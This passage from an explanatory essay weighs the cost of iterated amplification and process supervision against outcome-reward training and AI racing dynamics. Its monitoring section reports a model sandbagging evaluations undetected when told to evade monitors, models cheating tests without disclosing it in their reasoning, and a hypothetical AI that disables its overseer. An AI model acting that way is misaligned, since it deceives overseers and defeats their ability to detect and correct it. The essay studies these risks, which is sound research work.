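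Yue and colleagues found this pattern in tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models solved more with tens or hundreds. They concluded that reinforcement learning had mostly made the models better at finding solutions that the base models could already produce, and had narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Distillation from a stronger model did add new abilities.

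Some of the base models' success could be luck. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems, and usually found at least one sound solution. Luck is also unlikely to explain success in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

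Longer training produced a different result. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. It learned to solve some kinds of problem that the starting model never solved, however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, where the starting model was already strong, the score with many attempts stayed the same or fell, as Yue and colleagues would predict. DeepSeek had already taught the starting model long reasoning by distillation, so the experiment doesn't show that a base model would improve in the same way.

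The dispute also matters less for long tasks than for single problems. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. It will finish the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate to 95% per step, it will finish 36% of the time. Training makes the model useful for the task, even though the base model could already do each step some of the time.

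Results from frontier models suggest that pretraining, outcome rewards and long searches at the time of use can together go beyond what people already know. According to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, OpenAI had an internal version of Astra work on ten mathematical problems whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade, and claimed advances on them for less than $2,000 each. Willison noted that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent as much on without success. A few days earlier, Anthropic had reported that Claude found cryptographic weaknesses using $100,000 worth of tokens. Neither company's result shows how much outcome rewards contributed. But if one method can produce new mathematics, a method that only reproduces what groups of people would have thought of is far behind it.

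### What the dispute implies for amplification

If Yue and colleagues are right, amplification has an easier target, because the base model already contains the methods, including those that people can't explain, and an overseer only has to draw them out. The amplified system can generate many attempts and select the good ones, and distillation can then train the model to produce good attempts directly. Yue and colleagues also found that distillation adds abilities, which is encouraging if the amplified system has more knowledge than the model trained to imitate it.

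The overseer then has to choose as reliably as a program that knows the answer. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are correct, and the overseer accepts 95% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones. Half of the accepted answers are then wrong. If the overseer accepts only 1% of the wrong answers, 83% of the accepted ones are right. An overseer who is good by everyday standards can therefore produce poor training data when correct answers are rare. The judges in Ought's experiment let through one false claim in 25 at the most favourable cut-off, and they were checking simple statements about films.

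If longer training does find methods that the base model could never produce, amplification has to make discoveries too. This may be possible. Christiano and colleagues describe their scheme as closely related to expert iteration, in which a slow search finds better answers and a fast network learns to imitate them. AlphaGo Zero learned this way and became far stronger than any human player, but the results of its games corrected its training.

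In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators at first took for a mistake. A human overseer who had to judge each move by the reasons for it might well have rejected this one. An amplified overseer could have asked for the likely continuations and seen that the move led to good positions, but at some point it would have had to trust the model's estimate of a position. That trust would be reasonable if the overseer had a record of how often such estimates had proved correct. But that record is outcome data, so the overseer would be relying on the same kind of evidence as training on outcome rewards.

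### Tasks without a checkable result

Amplification is most disadvantaged where a program can check the answer, because an overseer would need more resources to produce the same signal and would make more mistakes.

Neither method can check the results of a choice between two transit systems in time. A developer using rewards has to rely on ratings from people or another model, so the rewarded model can learn only what its judges can recognise. Amplification would compete with ordinary human judgment here, and an overseer with ten capable assistants should judge a transit plan better than someone who reads it alone. This is the kind of case where amplification is most likely to have an advantage over unrestricted training, if it has one.

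Even this advantage isn't certain. Skills that a model learns on checkable problems, such as checking its own reasoning for errors, may carry over to planning and writing. Researchers are also finding ways to reward open-ended work, as Kwan and colleagues did without an answer key. On transit design, amplification will have to match models that have had both kinds of training.

Many tasks fall between the two. A program can test whether software works today, but not whether other engineers can maintain it in five years. The accelerator design can be checked, but only after years of construction. For such tasks, a developer could reward the parts that a program can check and leave the rest to an amplified overseer. Hubinger's list of proposals includes two that combine amplification with reinforcement learning. Such a mixture would probably come closer to matching unrestricted training than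 amplification alone, because it could use methods that nobody has explained. But the overseer would then have to judge work that depends on those methods, which is the problem Christiano described with the accelerator.

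## What has supervising reasoning instead of results cost so far?

*Process supervision* is the closest thing to iterated amplification that developers have tested on a large scale. A person marks each step of a model's solution as right or wrong, and a model learns from those marks. Under *outcome supervision*, a program or a person marks only the final result. A person who marks steps resembles an overseer in iterated amplification, because both judge a large piece of work through its small pieces. But the model chooses the steps, and no copies of it help the person judge them. The cost of process supervision is therefore evidence about one part of iterated amplification, its reliance on human judgment of reasoning.

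### A right answer by a wrong step

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) give an example from a model they trained at DeepMind. In the problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? The model correctly calculates that he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then writes that there are "2 days in a day" and gets 6 × 2 = 12 masks, which is the right answer.

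The answer is right, so outcome supervision rewards the whole solution, including the nonsense about days. Under process supervision, a person would accept the first step and reject the second.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) formalizes the difference. If a solution has *H* steps and step *h* deserves the reward *r*ₕ, process supervision reveals every *r*ₕ, while outcome supervision reveals only their sum. A program that checks final answers can provide even less information, since it would give the mask solution full marks.

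Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback on primary-school word problems, using a language model with 70 billion parameters. One version imitated solutions written by people, which counts as process supervision because the model learns every step. Another version saw five worked examples, wrote its own solutions to the training problems and learned from those that reached the right answer. In the test, each version wrote 96 solutions per problem. Its final answer was either the most common one or one chosen with the help of a *reward model*, a second model trained to score solutions using only whether their final answers were right.

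| Training | How the answer was chosen | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Most common | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarding right answers | Most common | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Rewarding right answers | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |

Supervising the reasoning did not reduce final accuracy, and it made the reasoning sounder. The figures in the last column are noisy because two people often disagreed about the same solution. The 19.8% could be as low as 8% if both had to object, or as high as 32% if one objection was enough.

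Supervising reasoning took more labeling work. Imitation needed hundreds of tokens of human writing per question, while supervising only the answer needed one to four. The difference hardly matters for a school problem, but an expert would need far more time to write out every step of a long engineering calculation than to look up the result.

Sound reasoning also made it easier to tell when the model was likely to be wrong. When the models could skip 30% of the questions, errors on the rest fell to about a fifth for the imitating model and a third for the one rewarded for right answers. On somewhat harder problems from another test, all the models got 60% to 70% wrong, however they were trained.

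The reward model trained only on final answers agreed with people's judgments of individual steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Apparently, learning to recognize a correct step was easier than learning to work out the answer. Rewarding a model according to this reward model's scores, instead of directly for right answers, cut the share of right answers with a wrong step from 12.4% to 5.5%, so outcome labels alone brought most of the benefit of supervising steps.

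Uesato and colleagues warned that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other domains, bad behaviour can improve the result. For example, an assistant rewarded for user satisfaction could steer people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action when the assistant takes it, the assistant gets no reward for the action's later effect on their preferences.

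They also thought process supervision would need help to compete in general. A program can score a computer chip's layout by its area and power consumption, but judging each design decision takes detailed expert knowledge. They named amplification and debate as possible ways to give people that knowledge. Their experiment did not test this, because a schoolchild could judge its steps.

### OpenAI's negative tax

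Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reported that process supervision had a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. This OpenAI study used a model based on GPT-4 and tested it on competition mathematics, which is much harder than simple word problems.

People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first mistake in each. A reward model trained to predict these marks scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is right, so one doubtful step can give a long solution a low score. Ten steps that each have a 98% chance of being right score 82%, but the score drops to 8% if one of them has only a 10% chance.

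With this reward model choosing among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem, the system solved 78.2% of a set of 500 test problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain over outcome supervision at about 8%. Lightman and colleagues also tried recent exams that the model could not have seen in training, choosing among 100 solutions:

| Exam | Questions | Reward model trained on outcomes | Reward model trained on steps | Most common answer |
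|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

On the three AP exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, the model trained on outcomes did worse than taking the most common answer. Comparing process supervision with such a weak baseline makes its lead look larger. The outcome-trained model was a strong baseline on the AMC competition problems, where process supervision won by only four points.

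The two reward models had also learned from different solutions. For a fairer comparison, the researchers used their large step-judging model in place of human labelers to train many small reward models on identical sets of solutions. Process supervision did better at every data set size. The researchers thought it helps because it shows where a solution went wrong. Most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so a model learns little from a label that only marks another attempt as wrong.

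This is good evidence for a negative tax in one respect, since choosing better among answers improves performance. It doesn't measure what Leike calls the development tax. Outcome labels were free because a program could check the answers, but supervising the reasoning required people to label more than 100,000 solutions, including those the researchers later discarded. If each took five minutes, the work would cost about $260,000 at the $31 an hour that AI trainers now earn on average, or $770,000 at Mercor's rate for experts. A frontier developer could easily afford either sum, but it would cover only mathematics, which is one of many subjects.

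The researchers saved labour by having people label mainly solutions that ended in a wrong answer but that the current reward model rated highly. In their small-scale test, each of these labels was worth about 2.6 ordinary ones, whereas Ye and Benton gained nothing from choosing which stories to label. But the method depends on knowing which answers are wrong, so nobody could use it to pick out the misleading analyses of a transit system.

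In an early phase of the labelling, which came closer to an overseer's work, people marked several possible next steps at each point, and the solution continued from a good one picked at random. If all the steps were bad, people could write their own. The solutions often got stuck in a series of reasonable remarks that led nowhere, or needed constant human correction. The researchers then had people judge complete solutions instead, and the early phase supplied only about 5% of the labels. Judging complete solutions apparently made better use of people's time than helping to build them step by step.

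Lightman and colleagues chose not to use the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, which matters a great deal for competition with today's models. Their result concerns choosing among finished answers, and they said it was unknown how far it would hold outside mathematics.

### Why DeepSeek did without step judges

DeepSeek tried step-level reward models early in developing R1 and dropped them. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons, and iterated amplification addresses each differently.

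It is hard to say what counts as a step in general reasoning. Each line of algebra is a natural step, but a one-page comparison of two transit designs has no obvious steps. This is a smaller problem for amplification, because the overseer's subquestions already divide the work.

It is also hard to tell whether a step is right. DeepSeek found that models may not label steps well enough and that people cannot label enough of them. Amplification is supposed to help by giving labellers copies of the model to consult, but neither OpenAI nor DeepMind did this.

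Finally, a model trained against a learned judge finds ways to exploit it, which DeepSeek called inevitable. Suppose the reward is the sum of the step scores. A real solution with five steps scored at 0.95 each earns 4.75, while 20 trivially true remarks scored at 0.99 each earn 19.8. The developer can retrain the judge to catch this, but retraining takes computation and complicates training. Amplification has the same weakness if it trains models on approval, but not if it trains them on imitation.

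DeepSeek did find step judges useful for guiding a search and for ranking finished answers, which fits OpenAI's ranking result. But the benefit was small compared with the extra computation they needed during large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek added that its failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

Models could also exploit learned judges of results. For tasks such as writing, where no program can check the answer, DeepSeek relied on human-made examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred updates. On such tasks, a developer who supervises only results still needs a judge that the model can't fool.

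Researchers are still working on step-level feedback. *VeriGate* (2026) combines it with a verifier in GRPO, the reinforcement learning method DeepSeek used. It argues that step judges help a model learn which part of an answer earned the reward, but are risky as the main source of reward. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with a program. Each operation has declared input and output types, and the program checks that every step matches them. This requires no human labels, and there is no learned judge whose preferences the model could exploit.

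Such checks would make step-level feedback much cheaper, but they catch only some mistakes. A program that checked the arithmetic in the mask problem would pass 6 × 2 = 12 and miss the error in "2 days in a day". According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, other researchers train step judges with formal proof tools. For models that act over many steps, some researchers estimate an action's value from the eventual outcome. These methods give developers more detailed feedback without asking people about the steps. That is an advantage for capability, but it removes the human judgment that would have led a safety researcher to choose process supervision.

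### What readable and safe reasoning has cost

Early work on learning from human feedback already found that safer training can reduce performance. Lightman and colleagues cite the InstructGPT paper of 2022 for this. DeepSeek's models give a more recent picture, because the company published scores for R1-Zero, trained by outcome rewards alone, and for several stages of R1, which it trained from the same base model to be readable and helpful as well:

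| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after a small set of readable examples | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |

Teaching the model to reason in a form people like lowered its performance at first. More reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss in mathematics, but the finished model still scored nine points lower than R1-Zero on one competition and four points lower on science questions. It was far better at programming and at doing what users asked. So many things changed between the two models that nobody can say how much of any difference came from making the reasoning readable.

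DeepSeek provides a clearer example of lost performance. Its R1-Zero model mixed languages in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that this made the reasoning easier to read but caused "a slight degradation in the model's performance". As in amplification, the developer restricts how the model thinks so that people can follow it. Amplification would probably require tighter restrictions than keeping to one language.

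Safety measures outside the model's training can also make it less helpful. On 1,120 questions designed to test safety, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% and refused or dodged 5.6%. With DeepSeek's separate risk control system, unsafe answers fell to 8.5%, but refusals and dodges rose to 27.3%. The share of safe and relevant answers fell from 69.2% to 64.2%. It also fell by five points for DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model. Few everyday questions are this sensitive, so most users would notice less of a loss.

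OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no such trade-off for GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's tests, Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refused fewer harmless ones. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks, it received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and Astra is a stronger model in general, so the safety training may still have made it worse in some way that the improvement hides.

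### Keeping the reasoning out of the reward

Developers have recently found a reason not to supervise reasoning. People can inspect the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If the model plans to pass a software test by copying in the expected outputs, it may write that down, and a monitor can catch it. But if training punishes the written plan, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it.

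OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes guidelines for reinforcement learning on frontier models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that one guideline is to withhold a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. This is outcome supervision adopted for safety. It resembles amplification only in restricting what the developer may reward, and it excludes the reasoning that amplification supervises.

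Graders accidentally saw the written reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with the company's analysis. A limited amount of grading of reasoning may therefore do little harm, though a developer could hardly rely on that.

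OpenAI has not said how much the rule reduces capability, but it likely has two drawbacks. The developer gives up a source of feedback, including the step-by-step feedback that worked so well in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. A grader that sees only the answer can't correct a reasoning error like "2 days in a day". The developer also has to find other ways to stop the model from cheating, and OpenAI suggests in its guidelines cleaning up the training tasks with AI agents and manual review.

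Monitoring the reasoning also takes computation. OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra that involves software tools, at what it calls a "significant compute cost". A monitor that used a tenth as much computation as the model it watches would add a 10% performance tax, which Leike thought might be prohibitive in a competitive market. More monitoring during training may also mean slower cycles, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

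Supervising reasoning could set a developer back most by ruling out some model designs. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Astra uses *recurrent depth*, a technique that leaves much less legible traces of the model's thinking. A developer who insisted on readable reasoning might have to give up this technique and whatever ability it adds. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much it adds.

OpenAI calls preserving readable reasoning a core goal of its research, yet it released Astra knowing that the model is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information, and when testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, several OpenAI researchers had signed a paper the previous year that called such monitoring valuable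 but "fragile".

A developer using iterated amplification has to choose between the two kinds of safety. If the amplified system scores each step of the distilled model's reasoning, the model learns to write steps that score well, and the reasoning becomes poorer evidence of what the model is doing. If the system scores only the answer, the reasoning stays informative, but nobody has approved it. The developer could try to get both by leaving the model's reasoning unscored and having the overseer judge a separate explanation that the model writes afterward. But the model would have to write more for every question, and the explanation might not match the reasoning.

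### Which tasks showed a cost

| Method | Kind of task | Effect on performance | What it shares with amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating people's worked solutions | School mathematics | About none | Learning from human reasoning |
| Judging steps to choose an answer | Harder mathematics and science exams | Better | Judging small pieces |
| Judging steps to train the model | General reasoning at DeepSeek | Too little gain for the computation | Judging small pieces, as in training on approval |
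| Rewarding reasoning in one language | General reasoning at DeepSeek | Slightly worse | Limiting how the model may think |
| Keeping reasoning out of the reward | Frontier reinforcement learning | Not published | Limiting what training may reward |

Supervising reasoning instead of results gave the clearest gain on problems with short solutions, steps that a person can check, and answers that a program can confirm. These experiments don't show whether it would help or hurt performance on tasks like choosing a transit system, because none of them had a person use capable assistants to judge steps that the person could not have judged alone.

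## Would competitive pressure make developers abandon the scheme?

A developer who trains by iterated amplification pays the whole extra cost, but the main benefit, a lower risk of catastrophe, goes to everyone, and nobody knows how large it is. Rivals that skip the scheme can get a stronger model for the same money, or an equally strong one sooner. Each developer therefore gains by skipping it, even if all of them would prefer that everyone used it.

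Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, made this argument about AI safety in general. They acknowledged that it depends on being first having an advantage, which isn't always the case. A company that enters a market later can copy the front-runner's research and knows more about what customers want. The race may also have no end, but developers would still hurry if staying ahead were valuable and the gap between them were small.

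Christiano said in 2018 that competitive pressure is, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem. If people could leave the race without losing to faster rivals, they could take as long as they liked to build AI carefully. He thought perhaps a third of the problem would remain without competition, because most people want to be richer soon. So an agreement between developers would not remove all the temptation to skip the scheme.

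### A race between two developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the argument mathematically. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster, worth 0 to everyone.

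A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, μ and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows how capable it or its rival is. If both take every precaution (a safety level of 1), each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9 = 0.54. The other team then has a reason to cut its own safety, and the cuts continue until both teams are at 0.5. Each team still wins half the time at that level, but its expected payoff has halved to 0.25. If one team went down to 0.4, its chance of winning would again rise to 59.5%, but its expected payoff would fall to 0.24.

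With *n* teams, the safety level at which the cuts stop is μ/(*en*), or 1 if that is smaller. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, or everyone's. For μ = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
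| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More rivals make a disaster more likely, except when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

The race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities, because the leader then takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. Two evenly matched teams therefore take almost none.

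The less a team gains by dropping a safety method, the higher μ is. If two teams know nothing about their capabilities, both take every precaution once μ reaches 2, when dropping all precautions gains a team no more than half the range of capability. Competitors can therefore keep using a safe method even if it puts them at some disadvantage. But with five such teams, μ would have to reach 5.

Real developers can test each other's released models but not their unreleased ones. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes this in a race model by making capabilities visible to rivals only after a delay. Secrecy may help less than Armstrong and colleagues' result suggests, because teams in their model choose once and can't react. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that respond to each other's progress. They found that hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace,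 according to Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

There is a little evidence about how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback. The researchers expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to move unsafely after their opponent had done so, and players who were behind made more unsafe moves than players who were ahead.

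If developers behave like the players in the experiment, those who are behind would drop iterated amplification first and the others would follow. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because the researchers looked for the pattern only after their main predictions had failed. An unsafe move in the experiment also endangered only the player who made it, while an AI catastrophe would affect everyone.

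### What one month of delay costs

Gan calculates what a laboratory loses by being slower than its rivals. Three laboratories compete for a prize that makes up half of the industry's total value, and arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning it. A laboratory that alone takes a month longer loses about 2.75% of its expected payoff, with 0.25% from waiting for the money and 2.5% from worse odds. If all three take a month longer, the odds don't change and each loses only 0.25%.

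A laboratory that delays alone therefore gives up 11 times as much as it would under a rule that bound everyone. It also gets only a third of the safety, because its rivals are as dangerous as before, so it gives up 33 times as much for each unit of safety.

In Gan's main scenario, three racing laboratories put half their computation into making models more capable, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. With two laboratories, the share would be 11% and the probability 53%; with four, they would be 95% and 81%. These figures aren't forecasts, because Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that racing laboratories would choose to put in half. The factor of 33 depends on the strength of competition Gan set.

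### How much of a lead would the overhead use up?

A developer who needs *k* times as much computation as a rival falls behind by the time it takes the frontier to grow by a factor of *k*. If the computation used for the largest training runs grows by a factor of *g* each year, the delay in months is:

delay = 12 × log *k* / log *g*

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates this growth at 5x a year for frontier language models. At that rate, needing twice the computation means a 5-month delay, and needing ten times as much means a 17-month delay. Epoch AI gives a likely range of 4x to 6x, which would make the longer delay 15 to 20 months.

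Better software shortens the delay because developers can do more each year with the same amount of computation. If software also improves by 3x a year, doubling the computation needed delays developers by about 3 months, and a tenfold increase delays them by about 10. Software may improve much faster than that. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, and possibly by a factor of ten or more. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* argues that the rate is even higher for developers who are catching up. A reader thought this was an overestimate but agreed that 3x was too low.

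Growth in computation could also slow down. The total power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by only 2.5x a year, and training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips forever. The table shows the delay in months under different rates of progress:

| Growth per year | 10% more computation | Twice as much | Ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation 2.5x | 1.2 | 9 | 30 |
| Computation 5x | 0.7 | 5 | 17 |
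| Computation 5x, software 3x | 0.4 | 3 | 10 |
| Computation 5x, software 10x | 0.3 | 2 | 7 |

Faster progress shortens the delay for a developer who needs twice the computation, but it doesn't reduce the disadvantage. The developer still has effectively half as much computation to work with, and each month of delay means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster.

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. With computation growing by 5x a year and software improving by up to 3x a year, a frontier developer that had to double its computation to use the scheme would keep only one to four months of that lead. If the scheme required ten times as much computation, the developer's new model would be worse than one its customers could already download.

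Leads over other closed developers are less clear. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra has the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, but it doesn't lead in software engineering. The frontier rises by about 14 points a year on this index, so a one-point lead equals less than a month of progress. A developer that had to double its computation would fall back by roughly four to six points.

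The conversion assumes that the scheme increases the computation needed for every part of training. If it affected only a small stage and added 10% to the total, as in an earlier example, the delay would be about three weeks, with computation growing at 5x a year and no gain from software. The conversion also assumes that the developer can't avoid the delay by buying more chips, and that enough extra computation would make up for the scheme's limits. The last assumption would fail if a model trained by amplification could never learn some abilities.

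Computation is also an imperfect measure of capability. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes the drop in computation to OpenAI's focus on the later stages of training. And the table leaves out delays that extra chips don't remove. In the earlier example, the ten two-week rounds alone took 20 weeks, nearly as long as the delay from doubling the computation.

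Delays can also grow from year to year if the scheme rules out some software improvements. Suppose everyone's computation grows 5x a year, and the rivals' software improves 3x a year but the developer's only 2.5x. The developer then falls about three and a half weeks further behind every year.

### How long would developers wait?

In December 2022, Christiano discussed these questions with Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture. Alfour was pessimistic because he saw developers racing to the bottom on safety, thought alignment was hard in ways people are bad at handling, and expected people to have little time to get better at it. He predicted alignment would receive 1% to 5% of total investment. Christiano predicted 5% to 50%, depending on how severe the risks looked.

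Their forecasts have different implications for iterated amplification. A 10% overhead takes up about 9% of the total budget, which is within Christiano's range but above Alfour's. An overhead that doubles the cost takes up 50%, the most that Christiano expected for all work on alignment.

They disagreed less about delay. Christiano expected safety concerns to hold developers back by 3 to 6 months if the risks looked significant but subtle. In a typical scenario where things go badly, he expected a delay of one to two years, and thought institutions and politics would make a longer one hard to achieve. Alfour agreed, and attributed much of the delay to the concerns of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. By the earlier conversion, 3 to 6 months would often be enough for a scheme that doubles the computation, while a tenfold increase would usually need one to two years.

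Whether developers accept the longer delay probably depends on what evidence they see. Christiano imagined an experiment in which an AI behaves well until it is smart enough to disable its overseer, then succeeds on its first attempt. He thought such evidence would persuade the leading laboratories if they also had reason to believe a real takeover was possible. Alfour expected people to dismiss it because it came from an artificial setting rather than the system they had already deployed.

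Alfour worried even more that the money would achieve little, because funders find it hard to recognise good alignment research. He added that it is hard to tell spending on alignment from spending on public relations. Iterated amplification could therefore also fail under pressure if a developer kept the name but gradually removed the expensive parts, for example by using fewer human decompositions or not inspecting the model between rounds.

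### Why a developer might pay anyway

Customers may pay more for a model they can rely on. Askell and colleagues expect this incentive to work when customers can tell how safe a product is, but they doubt customers can judge a complex AI system. This problem is especially serious for iterated amplification, because its main purpose is to improve answers that people can't check. For example, a city that can't evaluate transit plans may not notice that an amplified model has produced a better one, and would then have no reason to pay more for the model.

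Customers can more easily notice everyday errors. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost. In the model, competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits. But the provider may spend too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit.

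Suppose $1 million of additional training would save the agencies $1.5 million, and the provider could recover half of those savings through higher fees. The provider would get back only $750,000, so it would be better off not doing the training. A developer using iterated amplification is in the same position. Tsoy's model also leaves out catastrophic risks, which are the main reason for using the scheme.

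Liability gives a developer another reason to pay for the scheme, but a weak one for the largest accidents. Askell and colleagues note that a company can't lose more than it can pay. Suppose an accident would do $1 trillion of damage to other people, and the company responsible is worth $100 billion. A 1% chance of the accident then has an expected cost of $10 billion for society but only $1 billion for the company. Courts may also act too late if AI develops very quickly. And AI systems may harm people other than the companies that buy them.

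Regulation can stop rivals from leaving out precautions. Pharmaceutical companies are also in a hurry to sell new products, yet they don't compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure have together raised the minimum standard. In Tsoy's model, a required level of safety increases investment, though a very strict one could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. A regulator requiring iterated amplification would need to check whether a developer was doing it properly, which is harder than testing the finished model.

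Developers could also agree on a standard among themselves. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make such cooperation more likely:

- The companies trust each other.
- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company that cooperates loses little if others don't.
- A company that cheats gains little.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

Reducing the overhead helps with the third and fourth conditions, so it makes an agreement easier even if the overhead never reaches zero. But an agreement without enforcement may not last. In Gan's model, a voluntary promise to slow down to the best common pace fails because each laboratory gains by speeding up again. He draws a similar conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties or limit on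 speed.

Requiring every laboratory to do more safety work still helps in his model. If each has to put 25% of its computation into safety instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. The laboratories respond by raising the share of computation they spend on making models more capable from 50% to 75%, taking it from serving customers. The probability would fall further if they didn't. A standard that required iterated amplification might have a similar effect, with developers using some of the added safety to go faster.

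Developers would have the strongest commercial reason to adopt the scheme if nothing else worked as well, which is most likely on tasks whose results can't be checked. Leaving amplification out would then weaken a developer's product, so competition would favour the scheme, but only the parts that improve the product. If a model could split questions and combine answers as well as a person, a developer under pressure would have little reason to keep paying the person.

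### A method that looks safe enough

In the 2018 discussion of Christiano's prize, Wei Dai warned that developers might adopt the scheme too readily. Without a theory showing that models stay aligned through repeated rounds, he thought iterated amplification could become risky but extremely tempting to deploy. It could look safe even if nobody ever solved the hard theoretical problems, whereas some other approaches to alignment are obviously unsafe or unworkable until researchers solve them. Policymakers might then treat the remaining problems, such as inputs designed to manipulate the overseer, as too obscure to worry about while trying to win a war or save an economy.

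Gan's mathematical model shows a mild version of the effect Dai suspected. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and nobody changes speed, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63%. But the laboratories in the model respond by moving faster, so it falls only to 66%.

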